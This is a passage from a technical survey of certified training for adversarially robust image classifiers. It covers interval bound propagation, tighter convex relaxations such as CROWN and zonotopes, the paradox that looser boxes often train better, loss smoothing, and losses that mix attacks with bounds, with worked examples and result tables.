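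The perturbation radius also increases during training, rising linearly from zero, where the bound equals the ordinary loss, to its target. On CIFAR-10 this took 50,000 of the 100,000 training steps. Without the gradual increase, the best MNIST network trained at a radius of 0.4 reached only 11.35% accuracy, the same as labeling every test image "one".

The target training radius can be larger than the test radius. The network that did best on MNIST at a test radius of 0.3 was trained at 0.4, and for CIFAR-10 the training radius was 10% larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained at a larger radius generalised better to new images.

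### The results of 2018

Interval bounds and training on them both predate this work. Interval arithmetic goes back at least to the 1950s, and earlier verifiers such as Reluplex used it to bound the units of a network. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) then used such bounds in training, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. Abstract interpretation is a program analysis technique that runs a program on whole sets of values at once. They adapted it to networks and offered several shapes for representing these sets, including the box. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) confirms that their "Box domain" is the same as IBP.

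Gowal and colleagues added the cross-entropy loss on the bounds, the merged last layer and the training schedule. They also used much larger networks, in three sizes with 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden units. The largest had 17 million parameters. They could not scale the main competing method, by Eric Wong and colleagues, beyond the middle size, partly because it was slow. On the smallest MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD and two minutes with the competing method.

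They tested the networks with mixed-integer programming, a verification method that does not depend on boxes. Earlier studies had shown that a network trained on one kind of bound is often easy to verify with that bound and hard to verify with any other, so testing every network with IBP would have favoured their own method. Mixed-integer programming gives each undecided ReLU a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a general-purpose solver searches the combinations. The solver had ten minutes per image, with a faster linear relaxation as a fallback, and images that remained undecided counted as errors.

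The table sets their verified errors beside the best results they quote from earlier papers. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Images and radius | Earlier verified error | IBP: verified error | IBP: error under PGD | IBP: error on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 2.11% | 1.06% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 6.12% | 1.66% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 37.56% | 37.60% | 32.46% | 14.82% |
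| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 45.09% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 65.23% | 50.51% |

IBP succeeded most clearly at the larger radii. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 the competing method still did better, and on SVHN there was almost no difference between the two.

The improvement at 8/255 looks somewhat larger than it was. Gowal and colleagues also list a network with a verified error of 73.33% at the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255, but leave it out of their headline comparison. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, cite a later paper by Huan Zhang and colleagues to say that the training behind the IBP result also included some PGD. If so, this result came from a training loss that included attacks.

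Ordinary accuracy fell sharply. The CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 misclassified half of the unaltered test images, whereas the same design misclassified 16.66% after ordinary training.

Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its verified error at 1/255 was 93.87%, so about 6% of the images had certificates, more than the 0.1% that guessing among the 1,000 classes would get right. The network also misclassified 84.04% of the unaltered pictures. These certificates come from IBP alone because an exact solver would have been too slow for a network of this size.

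### Whether the network adapts to the bound

Gowal and colleagues trained provably robust networks using boxes, although many researchers had expected certified training to need much tighter bounds. They argue that this worked because the network adapts. Gradient descent can lower the bound by changing the weights so that the box fits more closely.

Training on a loose bound can favour a network that is easier to bound over one that is more robust. Suppose training replaces $h_2$ in the two-unit network with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.1)$ and leaves $h_1$ unchanged. The margin at the original input is still 0.3, but $h_1$ now reaches its minimum and $h_2$ its maximum at the same input, (0.5, 0.3), where both equal 0.2. The IBP lower bound on the margin rises from −0.1 to 0 and is now exact, but the true minimum margin falls from 0.1 to 0. As a result, the IBP loss improves from 0.744 to 0.693,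 while the true worst-case loss rises from 0.644 to 0.693.

Gowal and colleagues tested for adaptation in two ways. They first trained a small network on 13 points in a plane and tracked one of them during training. They sampled that point's perturbation set densely to plot the true set of outputs and compare it with the IBP box. The box was much larger than the true set at first, but fit it more closely as training went on.

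They then verified their full-size networks twice, once with IBP alone and once with the solver, which ran an exact search for up to ten minutes per image. On MNIST at 0.3, the verified error was 8.21% with IBP and 8.05% with the solver. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. The solver therefore certified hardly any images that IBP had missed.

This comparison could understate the looseness, because the solver sometimes ran out of time and its figures may be too high. The PGD errors give a firmer limit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network misclassified 65.23% of images under PGD, so the IBP figure exceeds the true robust error by at most 3.2 percentage points.

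The IBP bounds were looser at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP gave an upper bound of 55.88% on the error and the solver gave 49.98%, so the solver proved robustness for nearly 6% of the test images that IBP could not certify. IBP training also did worse than the competing method in this setting. One possible reason is that the box loss does less to make the network easy to bound when the radius is small.

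Adaptation also seems to use up some of the network's capacity. In the IBP-trained networks, most of the weights in the first layer's filters were near zero. Gowal and colleagues conclude that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent, and they therefore recommend larger networks. But larger networks make the intervals grow faster from layer to layer, which makes the start of training more delicate.

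### Shortening the training

The gradual increase in ε made IBP training slow. The CIFAR-10 network needed 3,200 epochs, or passes through the training data. Shi and colleagues attributed the slowness to two problems, one in the starting weights and the other in the ReLUs.

Networks start from random weights, and the usual recipes choose their size so that ordinary signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. In an ordinary signal, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so a sum over $n$ inputs grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. Interval widths involve absolute values, so nothing cancels and they grow like $n$. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected growth in width over one layer with $n$ inputs per unit as

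$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{width after}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{width before}]} = \frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|$$

The factor of ½ appears because the ReLU removes half the width on average. With Xavier initialisation, a common default, the growth is $\sqrt{n}/4$. A fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs therefore makes the intervals 45 times wider, and the layers before it have already widened them.

They remedy this by drawing the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the expected growth exactly 1. In the layer with 32,768 inputs, the average weight is then about 45 times smaller than under Xavier initialisation. They think the slow increase in ε in earlier work was partly a compute-intensive way of finding better starting weights.

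If a unit's upper bound before the ReLU is zero or less, the unit outputs zero for every input in the perturbation set. Its output interval then has no width, which tightens the bound, so IBP training tends to push units into this state. But a unit that is always off contributes nothing to the classification, and no gradient flows through it to switch it back on. Shorter schedules made this problem worse.

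Shi and colleagues counter it with batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values in each layer to a stable mean and spread. This moves the intervals towards zero, so fewer are entirely negative. Earlier certified networks used it in some layers or none, while Shi and colleagues put it after every layer except the output.

They also add two penalties to the loss while ε is rising:

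- The tightness penalty applies when the average interval in a layer becomes too wide compared with the intervals at the input.
- The balance penalty compares the units that are always on with those that are always off. It applies when one group contributes much more than the other to the mean or variance of the layer.

The weight on both penalties shrinks to zero as ε approaches its target, so the final stage of training uses the IBP loss alone.

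They then tested these changes separately on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, using a radius of 8/255 and only 160 epochs of training. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Version | Verified error | Error on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 69.43% | 57.08% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 69.21% | 57.21% |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 67.01% | 53.80% |
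| The same, with the new starting weights | 67.63% | 54.59% |
| The same, with both penalties but the old starting weights | 66.34% | 52.45% |
| All the changes together | 65.58% | 51.72% |

Batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the improvement, and nearly all of that comes from adding it to the one fully connected hidden layer. The new starting weights slightly worsened the result on their own and helped only when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that the smaller weights also shrink the network's outputs, which may slow learning while ε is still small. Their growth formula also ignores batch normalisation, which partly undoes the effect of the starting weights. They found larger benefits in deeper networks.

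The best single run reached a verified error of 65.03%, using IBP alone as the verifier. The 2018 network had reached 68.44% by the same measure after 20 times as many epochs. Shi and colleagues report that their training took 2.6 hours on one graphics card, against about 45 card-hours for the earlier schedule on a slightly different network. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they reached a verified error of 82.36% at a radius of 1/255 in 80 epochs, compared with 84.14% in 800 for the best earlier network. Networks trained on the shorter schedule still lost ordinary accuracy, and their best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 51.06% of unaltered images.

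## Tighter shapes, and why the loosest bound often trains best

In the two-unit example, IBP failed to prove robustness because a box contains no information about which values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ occur together. Tighter relaxations keep some of this information by bounding each unit with linear functions of the inputs instead of two constants. They prove more about a given network but take more computation. Networks trained with boxes often end up with higher certified accuracy than those trained with tighter relaxations, contrary to what researchers expected.

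### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

Suppose the value $v$ entering a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ is at least zero or $u$ is at most zero, the ReLU is linear over the whole interval and needs no relaxation. If $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, the ReLU is unstable, and its graph bends at zero. The smallest convex shape around this graph is a triangle:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l)$$

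Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) describe this triangle in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* as the most precise relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the triangle, like the box, is sound because it contains every point of the ReLU's graph and affine layers preserve containment.

In the example, the first ReLU is always on, so $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$. The value entering the second ReLU runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so the top edge of its triangle is $h_2 \le 0.75(x_1 + x_2 - 0.6)$. Subtracting this from $h_1$ gives

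$$h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 0.25\,x_1 - 1.75\,x_2 + 0.45$$

The right side is lowest at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, where it equals 0.05. This bound is positive, so it proves robustness, whereas the box's bound of −0.1 did not. The bound improves because $x_1$ raises both units, and most of its effect cancels before any input limits are substituted. A gap remains because the true $h_2$ at this input is 0.1, but the line allows values up to 0.15. With this relaxation, the example is provably robust for radii up to about 0.117, compared with 0.075 for the box and a true limit of 0.15.

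In a deeper network, the same cancellation requires backsubstitution. The verifier writes a margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer, then replaces each unit in that layer with its linear upper or lower bound in terms of the previous layer, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient. It repeats this until only the inputs remain.

The triangle has two lower edges, and keeping both can make the number of constraints grow exponentially with depth. CROWN, which is mathematically the same as DeepPoly, therefore keeps only one. It uses $h \ge 0$ if the interval extends at least as far below zero as above it, and $h \ge v$ otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the upper and lower lines.

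A zonotope uses two parallel lines instead. It describes every unit as a centre plus multiples of shared terms that each range from −1 to 1. In the example, let $x_1 = 0.6 + 0.1a$ and $x_2 = 0.2 + 0.1b$. Then

$$h_1 = 0.4 + 0.1a - 0.1b, \qquad h_2 = 0.1125 + 0.075a + 0.075b + 0.0375c$$

where $c$ is a new term that covers the gap between the two lines. The difference is $0.2875 + 0.025a - 0.175b - 0.0375c$, which is again at least 0.05. Every unstable ReLU adds a term like $c$, so the description grows from layer to layer.

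Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced training on boxes in 2018 and also proposed a hybrid zonotope that takes less computation. It treats affine layers exactly but replaces each unstable ReLU with a plain interval, so the description doesn't grow with network depth. In the example it gives −0.1, which is no better than the box.

### Why a poor dual solution still gives a valid bound

Finding the lowest margin over all the triangles is a linear program, and solving one for every training image would be too slow. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (2018) avoided this with duality, which replaces the constraints of a minimisation problem with penalties. In the example, only the top edge of the triangle matters. With a penalty weight $p \ge 0$ on that edge, the dual value is

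$$d(p) = \min_{x \in S,\; 0 \le h_2 \le 0.3} \Big[\, x_1 - x_2 - h_2 + p\,\big(h_2 - 0.75(x_1 + x_2 - 0.6)\big) \Big]$$

At any point that satisfies the constraint, the inner bracket is zero or negative, so the penalty term cannot raise the value. The minimum also ranges over points that break the constraint, which can only lower it. Therefore $d(p)$ never exceeds the lowest margin in the relaxation, which never exceeds the true lowest margin. Mathematicians call this weak duality. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) uses the same inequalities to certify bounds in pure mathematics.

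| Penalty weight $p$ | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.2 |

All four bounds are correct, and $p = 1$ gives the tightest. With $p = 0$, the constraint has no effect and the result is the box bound. A poor choice of $p$ can make the bound too loose to prove robustness, but it can never produce a false proof.

Wong and Kolter set the dual variables with a fixed formula, in a backward pass through the network much like the one that computes gradients, so training needs no solver. According to *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021), the resulting bound is equivalent to the zonotope's.

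Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a second neural network, the verifier network, to predict the dual variables. It takes the classifier's activations on an image and outputs a value for each variable. Training adjusts both networks to lower the resulting bound on the loss, which spreads the computation needed to find good dual variables over the whole training run. By weak duality, the bound is valid for any feasible values, even if the verifier network's predictions are far from optimal.

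Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues (2018) built a different bound for networks with one hidden layer. Across the perturbation set, the margin can fall by at most ε times the largest possible sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. The gradient depends on which ReLUs are on, so computing this largest sum exactly would require searching all combinations of on-off states and signs. Replacing each state and sign with a unit vector relaxes the search into a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Evaluating its dual requires only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and any choice of dual variables again gives a valid bound. Raghunathan and colleagues could therefore train these variables together with the network's weights.

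In the example, the semidefinite bound on the margin is about 0.059, slightly better than the triangle bound. But Jovanović and colleagues note that semidefinite methods work only for smaller networks.

### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

The lines around each ReLU depend on $l$ and $u$, so a verifier needs limits for every hidden unit before it can bound the margins. CROWN computes these limits by backsubstituting from every layer to the input, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP, by Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020), takes the limits of the hidden units from IBP and backsubstitutes only once, from the output, so its computation grows in proportion to the depth.

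That one backward pass still propagates a separate linear function for every rival class, which takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of classes. Kaidi Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's last layer. It bounds the sum of the terms $e^{-m_i}$ from above with a single linear function, so only one function goes back through the network, however many classes there are.

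| Relaxation | Margin bound in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Box (IBP) | −0.1 | About two forward passes |
| Hybrid zonotope | −0.1 | Description stays the same size with depth |
| Zonotope; Wong and Kolter's dual bound | 0.05 | One more term for every unstable ReLU |
| CROWN | 0.05 | Grows with the square of the depth |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.05 | Grows in proportion to the depth |
| Triangle | 0.05 | Constraints can grow exponentially with depth |
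| Semidefinite | 0.059 | Practical only for smaller networks |
| True minimum | 0.1 | |

### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues compared five relaxations. To measure tightness, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with standard training, then used each relaxation to try to certify the test images at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. The tightness score is the area under the resulting curve of certified accuracy, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and verified them with the same relaxation. The last two columns show whether the bound changes continuously as the weights change, and how complicated that change can be (its sensitivity).

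| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | low |
| Hybrid zonotope | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | high |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | high |

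The box is the loosest relaxation and produced the best networks. It also came first on SVHN and in three of the four pairings of a network with MNIST or FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. In the fourth, which used FashionMNIST, CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and the box 40.4%.

This is surprising because the hybrid zonotope is a tighter relaxation that certifies every image the box certifies, on any network. Jovanović and colleagues point out that its best achievable certified accuracy is therefore at least as high as the box's. A perfect optimiser would never do worse with it, so the problem must be how gradient descent searches for the weights.

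The paradox also depends on the radius. All the experiments in the table used large radii. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested smaller ones and verified every network with the same complete verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network trained on CROWN bounds with ordinary gradients reached 53.16% certified accuracy, compared with 45.36% for the same design trained on boxes. This fits the 2018 comparison by Gowal and colleagues, in which Wong and Kolter's approach did better than IBP at 2/255 but much worse at 8/255. But with a much smaller three-layer network at 2/255, box training was still slightly better, at 37.69% against 36.72%.

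### Jumps and bends in the training loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to discontinuity and sensitivity. They illustrate discontinuity with a tiny network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, where $x$ ranges from −1 to 1 and $w$ is a weight. For any $w$ up to 1, the network's true minimum is 1. If $w$ is just below zero, CROWN uses the lower line $h \ge 0$ and the bound is 1. If $w$ is just above zero, CROWN switches to $h \ge v$ and the bound drops to almost 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump, so gradient descent can step over it into a worse region and fail to return.

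Unlike box and zonotope bounds, hybrid zonotope bounds also jump when a ReLU changes from unstable to always on, because the method then switches from a plain interval to an exact relation.

Sensitivity concerns how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by δ, the box bound is piecewise linear in δ. A zonotope's bound uses the slope $u/(u-l)$, where $u$ and $l$ depend on δ, and later layers combine many such slopes into a ratio of two polynomials. For a network with three affine layers of 100 units each, their formula allows a degree of up to 60,000. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

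Sungyoon Lee and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a related explanation, that tight relaxations make the loss less smooth, meaning it varies more along the path training takes. Jovanović and colleagues object that the supporting theory assumes a limit on how fast the loss can change. CROWN, CROWN-IBP and the hybrid zonotope violate this assumption because their bounds jump.

The table only partly supports the two properties as an explanation. The box is the only relaxation that does well on both, and it performs best. But the properties don't predict the order of the others. CROWN-IBP does poorly on both yet comes second on CIFAR-10, while the hybrid zonotope does poorly on only one and comes last of the four relaxations that fitted in memory.

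A more controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of jumps. They loosened IBP by widening every interval by a fixed amount ω on each side before each ReLU. They compared this continuous version with others that widen each interval by an amount between 0 and ω, where the amount jumps as the interval's limits move. The versions with jumps are always tighter, and a setting $F$ controls how many jumps they have. The table gives the average certified accuracy on MNIST over four runs.

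| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.4% | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| Few jumps ($F = 1$) | 85.8% | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| More jumps ($F = 100$) | 86.1% | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Very many jumps ($F = 1000$) | 86.1% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

A few jumps did no harm, and the tighter bound slightly improved the result. With many large jumps, training failed, and the network's accuracy was 11.3%, which it could get by giving every image the same label. Discontinuity can therefore ruin training, but its effect depends on the number and size of the jumps.

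Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tight relaxations, but none of their modifications beat IBP. Keeping CROWN's lower line fixed at $h \ge v$ removes the switch between lines but creates a new jump where $u = 0$. Using the same line for ReLUs that are always off removes that jump too, but makes the bound much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN itself.

Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP defence avoids part of the problem by combining its loss with the plain IBP loss during training. Jovanović and colleagues report that this mixture often outperforms IBP alone.

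### How training makes the box itself tight

Gowal and colleagues had already seen boxes fit more closely as networks trained on them. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this effect with a ratio it calls propagation tightness, which is the width of the narrowest correct output interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means it is almost useless. For ReLU networks, the paper computes the ratio in the limit of a very small perturbation set, where no ReLU switches on or off.

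The two-unit network has a tightness of 0.5 because, for small ε, its true margin moves by up to 2ε while its IBP bound moves by 4ε. Raising $x_1$ raises the margin through $h_1$ and lowers it by the same amount through $h_2$. These effects cancel in the real network, but IBP adds their absolute values. Replacing $h_2$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.1)$, the change that made the IBP bound exact earlier, removes the path from $x_1$ through $h_2$ and raises the tightness to 1.

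Mao and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. In a network of two affine layers with no ReLUs, IBP is exact on every box only if all the paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign. In a network with $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, this leaves only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ input-output signs free. With ten inputs and ten outputs, 19 signs are free, and they determine the other 81. A network with exact boxes cannot use opposing effects that cancel, even if they would help it classify images.

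Random starting weights are far from meeting this condition. For two affine layers with 500 units between them, the expected tightness is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. Rescaling the starting weights, as Shi and colleagues do to stop the intervals from growing, does not improve tightness because it changes both widths by the same factor.

Training on boxes greatly increases tightness. Mao and colleagues proved this for networks without ReLUs, under restrictive assumptions about the gradients, and then tested it on ordinary networks. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP training, tightness rose with the radius and reached 0.98, whereas PGD training barely changed it.

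They also compared methods on a four-layer network. The comparison included COLT, a certified-training method by Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev that uses no box bounds. COLT's accuracies come from earlier publications.

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
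| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At a radius of 2/255, COLT certified over nine percentage points more images than IBP even though its network had almost no tightness, so provable robustness does not require tight boxes. At 8/255, the tighter network certified more images. IBP had the lowest standard accuracy at both radii. These results help explain why the paradox appears mainly at large radii, where the pressure towards tight boxes seems to make up for how much it reduces accuracy.

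The same pressure affects which network designs work. Adding layers normally helps a network fit its training data. But when Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on boxes at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. Widening the layers kept improving training accuracy, though by smaller and smaller amounts. On test images, doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised certified accuracy only slightly at 2/255, from 55.85% to 56.18%, and lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

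### What the relaxations can express

Low accuracy under IBP could mean that networks with tight boxes cannot represent good classifiers, or that such networks exist but training fails to find them. Several theorems are relevant to this question.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region while keeping their IBP bounds tight. For any tolerance, there is a finite network whose IBP interval, for every box of inputs in the region, matches the function's true range to within that tolerance at both ends. In principle, boxes can therefore certify an approximation of any continuous classifier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network is small or that gradient descent will find it.

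Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that IBP cannot prove. This does not contradict the approximation theorem, because that theorem lets us choose a network to suit a given function and tolerance, whereas here the specification is chosen after the network is fixed.

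They also show that for any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, separated by a distance of 2, that no network with one hidden layer can classify with IBP-provable robustness at that radius. The points are far enough apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap, so a robust classifier does exist.

Baader and colleagues asked which functions a network can represent so that the bounds are exact on every box, with no tolerance at all. They considered functions made of finitely many straight or flat pieces:

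- With one input, boxes can be exact for every such function that only rises or only falls. They cannot be exact for the absolute value $|x|$, which falls and then rises.
- CROWN with a fixed lower line and the triangle can also be exact for every convex function of this kind, including $|x|$. The triangle allows exponentially more networks that represent the same function exactly.
- Multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several ReLUs jointly, can be exact for all such functions of one input, using a single hidden layer.
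- With two inputs, no relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be exact for $\max(x, y)$, whatever the network.

The last result is striking because the maximum of $x$ and $y$ is such a simple function that two corners of any box determine its exact range. The obvious network computes it as $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle's top edge gives an upper bound of $(x + y + 1)/2$, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network avoids this kind of error on every box.

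Even so, the approximation theorem guarantees that some network has arbitrarily close box bounds for the maximum. The impossibility results therefore do not explain why trained networks fall so far short. They do show that tighter relaxations make more networks available to training, at least for functions of one input. Baader and colleagues hypothesise that tight relaxations would yield better networks if researchers could solve the optimisation problems.

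### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues attempted this by changing how training uses the bound. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights θ with its average over random changes to them:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \eta)\big]$$

Averaging turns a jump into a slope and makes small dips shallower. Balauca and colleagues prove that, unless the original loss grows extremely fast, the smoothed loss is continuous and has derivatives of every order. If σ is too small, the jumps and dips remain, and if it is too large, the loss becomes flat and the true minimum disappears or moves.

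Nobody can compute the average exactly, so they estimated its gradient in two ways. One method, called PGPE, compares the loss after adding a random change η to the weights with the loss after subtracting η from the original weights. Repeating this with many random changes shows which directions lower the average. PGPE never differentiates the bound, so it works even for bounds that have no usable gradient. The table shows the certified accuracy of a small three-layer network, measured with a complete verifier in every case.

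| Images and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beat the box in all four settings, as the optimisation explanation predicts. This reversal is partly due to the box doing worse with PGPE than with ordinary gradients. CROWN with PGPE beat the best result from ordinary gradients only at the two smaller radii, by 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained weights, unlike the runs with ordinary gradients, so smoothing may not account for the whole difference.

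PGPE is also slow, with some runs taking more than a week on eight graphics cards for networks with only a few thousand weights. The other method, randomised gradient smoothing, averages the ordinary gradients at randomly changed weights. Two samples per step were enough, so it needs only twice the computation of training on CROWN bounds and runs up to 40 times faster than PGPE.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, randomised gradient smoothing raised the certified accuracy of the five-layer network trained on CROWN bounds from 53.16% to 54.91%, and its standard accuracy from 65.43% to 67.88%. A wider version reached 59.34% certified accuracy, while a tuned method that combines an attack with box bounds reached 56.36% on the same network.

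It is not clear that these gains come from removing the jumps. A gradient contains no information about the size of a nearby jump, so averaging gradients does not recover the slope of the smoothed loss where the original loss is discontinuous. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge this. Yet on the small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the method reached 41.14%, compared with 38.95% for PGPE, which does account for jumps. They suggest that PGPE trained too slowly.

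Boxes kept their advantage at large radii even against smoothed CROWN bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the five-layer network trained on smoothed CROWN bounds reached 25.25% certified accuracy, and the one trained on boxes reached 29.12%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that networks need stronger pressure towards certifiability at this radius than CROWN provides. But the attack results indicate that the CROWN-trained network mainly lacked robustness itself. It withstood the attacks on only 25.93% of the images, so even a perfect verifier could have certified less than one percentage point more. Starting from box-trained weights and continuing with smoothed CROWN bounds gave 29.25%, barely above the starting point.

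CROWN also limits the size of the networks, because its bounds take so long to compute. Even without smoothing, Balauca and colleagues could not train the seven-layer design that most leading methods use. Their best CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had 1.25 million parameters. Seven-layer networks with 17 million parameters, trained on a mixture of attacks and box bounds, certify more than 63% of the images at the same radius. In 2026, De Palma still describes IBP as the most successful choice for training directly on bounds, and attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of the loosest relaxations.

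## Losses that mix an attack with a bound

Networks trained with box bounds are easy to verify but misclassify many ordinary images. More recent methods make fewer of these errors by adding an attack to the training loss. The loss is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and its value depends on how strong the attack is. The certificates do not depend on the attack, because a separate verifier computes them on the finished network.

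### Why full boxes over-regularise a network

Regularisation is pressure during training towards simpler networks. Too much of it leaves a network unable to fit the data. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, trace this problem in IBP to the two parts of its margin bound:

$$\underline{m}_i = \bar m_i - \delta_i$$

Here $\bar m_i$ is the centre of the margin's interval and $\delta_i$ is its radius. Training can improve the bound by raising the centre, which roughly means classifying better, or by shrinking the radius, which makes the network respond less to its input.

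In the two-unit example, the IBP interval runs from −0.1 to 0.6, so its radius is 0.35. The true range, from 0.1 to 0.5, has a radius of 0.2. The remaining 0.15 comes from combinations of hidden values that no input produces, but training still penalizes it.

Müller and colleagues measured how much this pressure conflicts with accuracy. They trained networks for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 and compared the gradients of each network's training loss and the ordinary loss. A cosine similarity of 1 means both losses push the weights in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. The similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR, their own method, which uses much smaller boxes.

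Shrinking the box helps more than proportionally. An affine layer multiplies the radius by a fixed factor, between 10 and 100 for most of the layers they measured. A ReLU behaves differently. If its input lies well below zero, a small box around that input produces no output width at all, but a large box reaches past zero and does. Let $r$ be the radius before the ReLU, $r'$ the radius after it and $v$ the centre of the incoming interval. Then

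$$\frac{d}{dr}\,\mathbb{E}[r'] = P(v > r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(-r < v < r)$$

If negative centres are more common than positive ones of the same size, this slope increases with $r$. Suppose three quarters of the centres are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the rest evenly between 0 and 1. A radius of 0.1 before the ReLU gives an average radius of about 0.026 after it, and a radius of 1 gives 0.375. Making the incoming radius ten times larger therefore makes the average outgoing radius about 14 times larger. Trained networks have more ReLUs off than on, and the effect compounds over several layers.

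### COLT, IBP-R and TAPS

COLT, the method by Balunović and Vechev that certified well without tight boxes, runs its attack inside the network. It encloses the possible outputs of a hidden layer in a zonotope and searches the zonotope for the point with the highest loss. Training proceeds layer by layer. In the two-unit network, such a search could end at $h_1 = 0.2$ and $h_2 = 0.15$, where the margin is 0.05. No input produces this point, so the attack can overstate the true worst case. It can also understate it, because the search may miss the worst point in the zonotope.

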